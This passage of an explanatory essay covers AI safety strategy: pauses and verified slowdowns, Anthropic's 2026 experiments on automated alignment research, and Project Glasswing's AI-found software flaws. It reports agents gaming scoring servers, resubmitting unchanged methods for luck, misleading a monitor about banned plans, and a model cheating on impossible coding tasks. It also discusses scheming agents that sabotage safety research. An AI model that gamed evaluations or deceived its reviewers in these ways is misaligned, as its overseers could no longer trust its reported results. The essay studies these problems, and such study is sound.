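John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that the framework describes arguments about AI better than it describes AI itself. He pointed out that every project has its own frontier and its own safety range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had considered more complicated versions and preferred the simple one. The objection matters most for restraint, because a project can extend its own safety range alone, but its restraint gives the world little extra time if its rivals carry on.

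The best time for this work is when AI can radically improve the security factors but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Carlsmith calls this the "sweet spot", and better precautions widen it. A pause during the sweet spot is more useful than an earlier one because both AIs and humans can use the extra time for research. A later pause, in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", would mean working with systems that could already take over and relying on them not to try.

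The strategy has five steps, and each could fail:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it with better precautions. It may not exist. Any AI capable enough to help this much might also be able to disempower humanity, which is close to Yudkowsky's argument about pivotal acts.
2. Stay there as long as possible. A project with a short lead cannot stay long unless its rivals slow down too. Carlsmith admits that people have good reason to distrust anyone who promises to race to the brink and brake at the last moment.
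3. Get useful safety work out of the AI. Its supervisors may be unable to tell good work from bad, and a misaligned AI might do safety research badly on purpose while helping properly with capabilities.
4. Do a great deal of this work. Companies may prefer to use their AI for other things, as Anthropic's small share of compute for safety suggests.
5. "Hopefully things are a lot better after that." Once a project builds AI that could take over, its safety depends on the AI's motives, and precautions that only limited what weaker systems could do may no longer be enough.

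Sabotage is the most troubling of these failures because it could go unnoticed. A project might use its whole lead for safety research, get results that look good, and move on to a more dangerous system with false confidence.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called d/acc in 2023. The "d" stands for words such as defensive, decentralised and democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin wants people to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones, against threats that include pandemics and authoritarian governments as well as AI. Carlsmith's proposal is narrower because it concerns only AI labour and the alignment problem, and he thinks this makes it easier to see how a feedback loop could start. The two proposals could also conflict, because a worldwide limit on AI might need a powerful central enforcer, which would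 go against d/acc's aim of decentralisation. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* raises the possibility that good enough defensive AI would make pauses less necessary, but notes that defenders must secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one.

### How AI could help rivals verify a slowdown

The second step depends on several projects showing restraint at once, which AI could help bring about. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines a race between two countries. Country A believes that if it builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and that A will lead the world if humanity survives. If country B builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and B leads if humanity survives. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10% and the outcome is somewhere between A's preferences and B's.

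To see what A should do, suppose that A values a world it leads at 1, a world B leads at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The risks are Carlsmith's and the values are only illustrative. A's expected results are then:

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
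| A rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35 |

A does better by holding back if B holds back, and by rushing if B rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by rushing whatever the other does. The difficulty is that A cannot be sure what B is doing. If p is the probability that B is secretly rushing, A should hold back when

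0.675(1 − p) + 0.2p > 0.5(1 − p) + 0.35p

which is true when p is below about 54%.

Say A's intelligence services put p at 60%, so A is about to rush. The two countries then agree to inspections in which AI helps search for hidden projects. The inspections would find two out of every three such projects and never raise a false alarm. They find nothing in B. The chance that B is cheating falls to (0.6 × 1/3) / (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4), or 33%, so A now does better by holding back, even though the inspections are imperfect. They would also give B less reason to start a secret project.

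Inspections would not help if A cared much more about who leads. For example, if A valued a world led by B at 0 and a shared world at 0.5, mutual restraint would be worth 0.45 to A, while rushing alone would be worth 0.5. A would rush even if it knew B was holding back, and would need some other reason to stop, such as the threat of sanctions. A government that did not believe in the risk at all would also rush.

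Much of verification is engineering work that AI could speed up. For example, chips could report their location or limit their speed, and data centres could prove what kind of training they had done. AI could also help earlier by finding terms that both countries prefer to a race.

Deciding when a country may resume development is harder. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's confidential safety evidence without building AI itself, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft they do not make. Carlsmith doubts that this would work between rival countries A and B. A would assume that some international inspectors secretly worked for B, and any methods they leaked would speed up B's hidden projects. He suggests AI-assisted verification as a possible solution. For example, an AI inspector could study A's system, answer a question both sides had agreed on, and then be deleted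 along with everything it had learned. But both countries would first have to trust the inspector. B would fear that A had tampered with it, and A would fear that it had a hidden way to leak secrets.

Ideas are also much harder to monitor than chips. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Software progress is now faster, and with a halving every 4.5 months, the same projects would need about 15 months and two and a half years. A pause would slow this progress by leaving fewer chips for experiments, whereas automated research would speed it up. Carlsmith thinks limits on compute could work for at least a few years. On the newer figures, that seems optimistic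 unless the limits also slow research considerably.

All of this assumes that governments want to slow down. Carlsmith notes that if they could already halt AI development and lack only the political will, it is unclear how much AI labour would help. Better evidence of danger might strengthen that will, so risk evaluation may have to come before verification.

### Is there really a safety feedback loop?

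Some critics of Carlsmith deny that safety has a feedback loop like the one for capabilities, in which more capable AIs are better researchers. They argue that a better alignment method doesn't make researchers more capable, and only lets a project use the more capable AI that the capabilities loop produces. Carlsmith partly agrees, noting that a project that stops increasing capabilities also stops getting better AI for its safety work.

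The critics also point out that capability researchers get clearer feedback. They can measure whether a model solves more problems or earns more money, and if an experiment fails they can try again. Safety researchers often have to rely on human judgement, and a serious mistake with a very powerful system might be permanent.

One reply to the critics is that a workforce can achieve a great deal without growing. In an online debate about Carlsmith's proposal, a defender of automated research imagined a company whose AIs surpass top human experts at research and sincerely try to do the right thing. The company would have the equivalent of about 3 million researchers working for a year and give a fifth of their effort to safety. In two months they would do as much as 10,000 top experts in about eight years. The critic answered that this assumes the hardest problem is already solved, because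 the AIs are highly capable and aligned from the start. The defender put the chance that such systems would secretly work against their developers by default at about 40%.

The calculation weakens the objection. A project's safety loop does not need to run as fast as its capability loop if the project can pause long enough to finish the necessary work before each step. But then the strategy depends on restraint, and an AI that sabotages research could waste the pause. In his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith accepts that automating alignment research could fail in many ways. He still thinks projects should try extremely hard, because counting on any of the alternatives would be unwise.

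The useful abilities might also arrive too late. If AI learns to automate capability research well before it can help with alignment, capability research gets a head start, and safety research may never catch up. There is some sign of this in 2026. AI's gains have been largest on tasks with checkable answers, and the AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff rejected were safety work.

This problem should affect some protective uses less than others. Engineers can test whether a chip reports its location correctly or whether a repair closes a security hole, so AI may become good at these tasks about as early as it becomes good at capability research. It is far harder to check whether a new alignment method will work on a much more capable system. Carlsmith says the sweet spot for coordination may come earlier than the one for alignment research. If it does, a project should put its first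 capable systems to work on verification and software security, which could give it and its rivals more time for alignment.

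## Can AI do the safety research in time?

Automated alignment research is AI safety research done largely by AI systems. Without it, safety research could fall far behind in a fast takeoff. Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 give the best evidence so far on whether AI can do this work. The AI agents in these experiments did well on problems with a numerical score. There is much less evidence about problems without one, such as deciding whether a new model is safe to use.

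### A chain of AI researchers

OpenAI adopted the idea as a company plan in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligence. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI about as good as a person at alignment research, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the first of the two experiments.

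*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes such a plan as a chain of numbered agents. Developers build Agent 0 and confirm that it is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Many copies of Agent 0 then work with people on ways to align Agent 1 and test the result. If the evidence is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, and its copies join the research on Agent 2. The developers hope that each step up in capability is small enough for the previous generation to manage.

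People delegate more at each step. At first the agents write code, run experiments and look for misbehaviour, while people set the goals and interpret the results. Later the agents propose whole lines of research and their own measures of success, and people act more like a funder reading its grantees' reports. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research.

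His main milestone is AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks a project should aim for this before superintelligence because it can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the research AI and use it to help with the remaining alignment work.

The risk of failure grows with each handover in the chain. If each handover had a 98% chance of going well, the chance of ten in a row going well would be about 82%. A misaligned Agent 3 would also help judge Agent 4, so one bad handover could make the evidence for every later one unreliable.

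### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

As AI improves, people will have to supervise work they cannot fully judge. For instance, if an AI writes a million lines of complicated code, reviewers may not be able to tell whether it is safe to run. This is hard to study directly because nobody has the correct answers to check the reviewers' judgments against.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a substitute. They put a small AI model in the place of the human supervisor and a larger one in the place of the superhuman AI. The method, called weak-to-strong supervision, has three steps:

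1. Train the small model on a task using correct answers. Its accuracy is the "weak" performance. It then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
2. Train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the "weak-to-strong" performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the "strong ceiling", the best the large model can be expected to do.

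The result is a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small teacher model is right 60% of the time, and the large student model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. If the student reaches 70% when trained on the teacher's labels, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

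A student can outperform its teacher because a large model may already be able to do the task after its initial training, so the teacher's labels only have to bring out that ability. But the student could also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. When Burns and colleagues used a teacher at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to train GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its confidence in its own answers. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

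The substitute differs from the real case in two ways. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas a superhuman AI will have few or no superhuman examples to learn from. A superhuman AI will also be very good at predicting people, so it may copy its human supervisors' errors more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model.

### Nine agents on one problem

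*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment that gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, shared a forum and code store with the others, and could submit methods to a server that returned their PGR. The teacher and student were small open models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and their main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction and left it to plan its own work.

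Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the accuracies in the example above, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

People could still understand what the agents had done. One method, which scored 0.78, estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong, combined the teacher's labels with the student's own initial predictions, and trained the student on the result. Checking such methods took the researchers far less time than inventing them would have. They also found that the agents did worse with a fixed workflow. Without separate starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human score,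 rather than more than four times.

The comparison favours the agents, which worked many more hours than the two people. They could also submit as many methods as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test. Two further trials are more informative. In the first, researchers applied the two best methods to mathematics and coding tasks (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

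The other trial used a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's own training system. The "unreliable witness" method improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers tried only one method and suspect that they drew out the model's opinions too crudely. Even so, the agents' success on small models did not carry over to the kind of model a project would need to align.

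The agents also cheated, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher.
- In coding, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents wrote tests, ran the programs and read off the answers.
- An agent also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, and which of these groups were more often correct.
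- One agent trained the student from many random starting points, kept the luckiest version and built on it.
- Agents changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose. This revealed the correct answers to the questions they were least sure of.

The team disqualified these entries, but whenever it closed one loophole, the agents found others. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Such tricks do little harm in a small experiment, but in a takeoff, a project that missed one could mistake a way to score well for a way to supervise its next model.

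### Repairing ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical job of training misbehaviour out of existing models. The ten failures included deception (stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, obeying disguised harmful requests, and exploiting loopholes in a task.

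For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. On each of three to five public benchmarks, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method closed. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which favours even progress. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 30%, and a method that closed none of the gap on one of them would score zero.

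This time the researchers designed the experiment to resist cheating. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and a separate Claude monitor checked whether the code matched the paper. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

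The researchers kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten, the top-scoring method did better than no treatment. They then used Petri, a tool in which an AI stages difficult conversations to provoke misbehaviour, and found improvements on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, their gains did not carry over to other tests. A project therefore needs several good measures of a failure before it can use AI to fix it.

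According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They averaged 85% on deception, where six human researchers averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Twenty-eight researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They think people should choose the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. The cost supports this, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model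 fees and a researcher $150. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to their results.

A Claude monitor read all 1,601 records of the agents' work, and the researchers excluded 39 of them, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten agents made training data that imitated the benchmarks, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some did more than one of these. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor relied largely on agents writing down their intentions, which later models may not do.

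The last part of the study is the closest anyone has come to testing a link in the chain. Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The result is impressive, but it was measured with the same kind of Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, and the test covered only the ten known failures. The researchers also did not check whether the repairs would survive further training on other tasks.

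### How honest research could still mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and their co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the chain could end in disaster even if no agent ever sabotages its research. They worry about the document used to decide each handover, which they call the overall safety assessment. It estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research too, the assessment must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough.

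Nobody can measure the main quantity directly, because that would mean giving the new agent a real chance to cause a catastrophe and watching what it did. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, examinations of the model's internal workings, and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the new agent. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people rarely make mistakes when identifying pictures of buses, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus.

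Errors on such tasks may be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Developers train AI on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. An AI can also make mistakes that a person would not think of. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Reviewers may have too much to read, and they may eventually be unable to follow some arguments.

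Scientists can usually recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to give it up. Alignment researchers may not get a second try, because developers could deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the error.

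Even correct papers can together lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a project initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its new agent is scheming. Its AI researchers publish ten papers, each reporting a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. The new agent passes all ten tests. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent would pass them all with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, so the chance that the new agent is scheming also falls to about 0.1%.

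Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a wrong assumption about how AI systems behave, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. The chance that the agent is scheming is then (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 9%, roughly 90 times as high as it would be without the possibility of a shared error. A hundred more papers built on the same assumption would leave it at about 9%.

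Shared flaws of this kind are more likely when copies of one model do all the research, because the copies have the same weights and training. Human researchers share biases too, but rival groups tend to make different mistakes and to point out each other's. A project could rely on fewer papers, but it would then have to trust whoever chose them.

### Which research a fast takeoff needs

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it, and thinks alignment includes all three kinds:

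| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | Whether a number improves | Raising PGR, reducing deception on benchmarks |
| Ordinary empirical science | Experiments, and whether predictions come true | Studying a model's internal workings, or how training carries over to new tasks |
| Conceptual | Thinking and arguing | Imagining new threats, weighing all the evidence for safety |

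Both Anthropic experiments tested AI on research tasks that were scored. The line between such research and research that depends on judgement is not sharp, because even work that looks checkable involves many small judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and which results to report. People have a good record of evaluating empirical science but a much weaker one of settling conceptual disputes.

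A project in a fast takeoff would need scored research to repair known faults in each new model quickly. It would also need an overall safety assessment before each handover, which is partly conceptual work. On the 17-month path to a tenfold speed-up, software efficiency eventually doubles about every two weeks. If people took a month to assess each new generation, the project would have to either wait for them, which could let rivals catch up, or let AI write the assessment. Competition therefore gives a project the most reason to delegate the assessment, which is also the most dangerous work to delegate.

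Scored research could also be too slow. The August agents could test roughly 150 methods in two days because each training run took half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, which could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities. If each trial took three days, five agents would need 90 days to run 150 trials. A project with an 18-day lead would have time for only 30. More chips would allow more trials at once, but the agents improved their methods by learning from earlier results, so some trials would still have to run one after another.

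New models may also have faults that nobody has thought to measure. Agents cannot work towards a benchmark that does not exist, and METR's experience suggests that AI is not yet good at designing new ones.

### Why some researchers remain hopeful

Leike is among the most optimistic. His 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* argues that people never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need one model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. They should be able to check such a model because alignment research is their own field. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he made the related point that evaluating work, including alignment research, is easier than producing it.

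Leike also thinks progress in many areas of alignment is already measurable. He accepts that AI may lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, but says agents could make up for it by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting results. The April experiment fits this view, since the agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

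Leike is also encouraged by progress on real models. In Anthropic's automated audits, the models it released in late 2025 behaved much better than those from six months earlier, and much of the improvement came from simple changes to the training data. But Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, tried to cheat 45% of the time when it faced impossible coding tasks, according to Anthropic figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite focusing on them for much of the year. This is a serious gap in his case, because assessing a new model is a hard fuzzy task.

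Carlsmith proposes automating the research in order of difficulty. Empirical research is easier to check, so AI should do a huge amount of it first, including experiments on how to supervise conceptual work. He expects that the first expert-level AI alignment researchers won't require any major conceptual advance that people can't test. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, since they want AI to do biology and business strategy. But he worries that the solutions may come too late.

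Anthropic hopes the April experiment could itself help, because if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in every field, people could use it to train better judges of fuzzy research. No method has worked in every field yet, and the best one from April lost half its score when it was applied to coding.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers try to catch and correct misalignment, without requiring certainty that a model is aligned. They would test each model in about half a dozen ways, such as examining its internal workings, provoking it in staged scenarios and monitoring it after release. When a test found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. No single test is reliable, but a misaligned model would go undetected only if all of them missed it.

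The essay admits that repeated testing can select for models that happen to pass. With many varied tests, developers might safely repeat the process thousands of times, but with two or three tests, a handful of rounds could be too many. The plan also covers only AI that is about as capable as human experts, and it depends on the tests failing for different reasons. The example of the ten papers shows that this is easy to assume and hard to confirm. A team could check it by building a deliberately misaligned model and trying to get it past every test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise for research, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

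Companies would also have to devote enough resources to safety research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that safety received about 12% of the compute for Anthropic's AI-driven research in one week of July 2026, double its share of the company's AI research as a whole. So Anthropic's safety research is not behind its other research in using AI, but capabilities research still gets most of the compute.

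Wen and colleagues expect that designing good evaluations will replace coming up with ideas as the main limit on alignment research. A project can do much of that slow work before a takeoff by building varied benchmarks and practising on models with hidden flaws. But it cannot prepare in the same way for faults that first appear in models it has not yet built, and it will need time to stop and study those when it finds them.

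## Can AI defences keep up with AI attacks?

An AI that finds security flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so a project could protect people by giving defenders its model first. Anthropic has tried this since April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Its partners have found serious flaws much faster than before, but people have not been able to check and repair them nearly as fast. Meanwhile, AI has become far better at breaking into networks and has found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet.

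### When better AI favours defenders

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) examines how the balance shifts when both sides invest more in a technology. In many of its models, more investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. One of its examples is the search for software flaws. An attacker can usually find a flaw the defender missed while searching is hard, but once searching is good enough, the defender finds nearly every flaw and leaves little to attack.

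A small calculation shows why this happens and how it could fail. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker's AI and the defender's AI each have a chance p of finding any one of them. The defender repairs a share f of the flaws it finds before anyone exploits them. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws the attacker can use is:

100 × p × (1 − f × p)

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Defender repairs all it finds | Defender repairs half | Defender repairs a tenth |
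|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 82 |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker does best when both AIs are mediocre, and improvements beyond that point favour the defender. But if the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, every improvement in AI helps the attacker. Real searches are correlated, because similar models find many of the same flaws. This helps a defender who searches first, provided it then makes the repairs. A head start is therefore valuable mainly because it gives the defender time to make them.

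### Who got the model, and why others did not

Anthropic began Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

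Anthropic first gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved the members into a wider scheme with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

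Anthropic kept the model from the public because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon. It wrote that securing the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

Much of the software that companies rely on is open source, meaning that anyone can read and reuse the code. Its maintainers are often volunteers. For flaws in this software, the process has five steps:

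1. The model reads the code, reports possible flaws and estimates how severe each one is.
2. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists.
3. Anthropic sends the maintainers a detailed report.
4. The maintainers design, test and release a patch. For serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, this took two weeks on average.
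5. Everyone who uses the software installs the patch.

People who find a security flaw customarily keep it secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. The delay gives users time to install the patch, which can take them much longer than it should. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, many of which still lacked the patch. A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. AI makes that comparison faster, so users have less time to update.

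Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives figures for most of this chain as of 22 May. By then the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, and these fared as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
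| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 flaws that nobody at Anthropic had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive findings directly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts flaws of every severity and gives totals of 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches.

People checked some of these flaws and found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as severe as the model had estimated. The bottleneck was the human work needed afterwards. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough, and they were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports from other people.

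Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle security reports were overloaded before Glasswing began. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the data odd and objected that outsiders had to take the company's word for the details. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If that is right, the defenders' head start was shorter than Anthropic believed.

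### What the November count shows

The first of Anthropic's reasons should have mattered less over time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 (0.6%) as fixed. Since 8 September, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, or about 215 findings a day and one fix every four days.

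VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its totals come from Anthropic's own ledger, and its starting figure of 23,019 findings matches the one Anthropic published in May. The ledger's accuracy is a bigger concern. In an earlier analysis for VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted that in September the ledger marked 202 findings as fixed while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, so the 15 fixes may partly reflect slow record-keeping. VulnCheck's own search found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A CVE entry does not prove that a patch exists, but 217 is probably only about half the true number of fixes.

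It also leaves out the repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than the ledger's total for all open-source projects. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its systems. In all, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but nobody has published how many they repaired.

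Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the findings reported to them by September, when the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not fixed. This share is higher than the 0.6% because most of the 37,966 findings had not reached any maintainer. It is still far below the half that the calculation above requires.

Companies that own their code repair it much faster. Anthropic's Claude Security tool scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, nearly ten times the ledger's total after seven months. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model already available to the public. A company can order its engineers to make a repair the same day, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have to fit repairs around a job and family.

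Maintainers also complain about the quality of the reports. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In curl, a program that very many devices use to transfer data, five findings from Mythos Preview yielded one real vulnerability. In October Anthropic started an opt-in service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, who have the least time for it. Of the service's 34 public reports about curl, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to judge nine. Curl is only one project, though, and programmers have examined its code more closely than most.

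Waiting is also risky. VulnCheck had warned that others would find the flaws left in a queue. The ledger listed two findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, and 18 of the flaws had patches before Anthropic reported them. Some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but if honest researchers are finding the same flaws, attackers can too. VulnCheck knows of only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that attackers have used. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, though it could equally mean that defenders fixed the important flaws first.

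Meanwhile, defenders' head start is running out. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In 2025, tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of six to ten months. At the present gap, attackers would have got a free model as capable as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that the pattern may not hold for leaps as large as Mythos Preview's. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

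Anthropic estimated in May that its open-source scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. To fix those within six months, maintainers would have had to repair 650 a month. VulnCheck counted an average of 63 catalogued flaws a month, so repairs would have to go about ten times faster. More money for maintainers, and AI that writes and tests patches as well as reporting flaws, might achieve that. A fast takeoff would allow much less time than six months. An average patch takes 14 days, so a project with an 18-day lead would have four days left for every other step.

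### How good AI has become at attacking

AISI tests models' ability to attack with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step range The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

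AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for offices, administrators and researchers. It has encrypted internal traffic, protection on individual machines and no planted way in. The model started with a network connection but no password, and had to work out for itself how to take control of the research systems.

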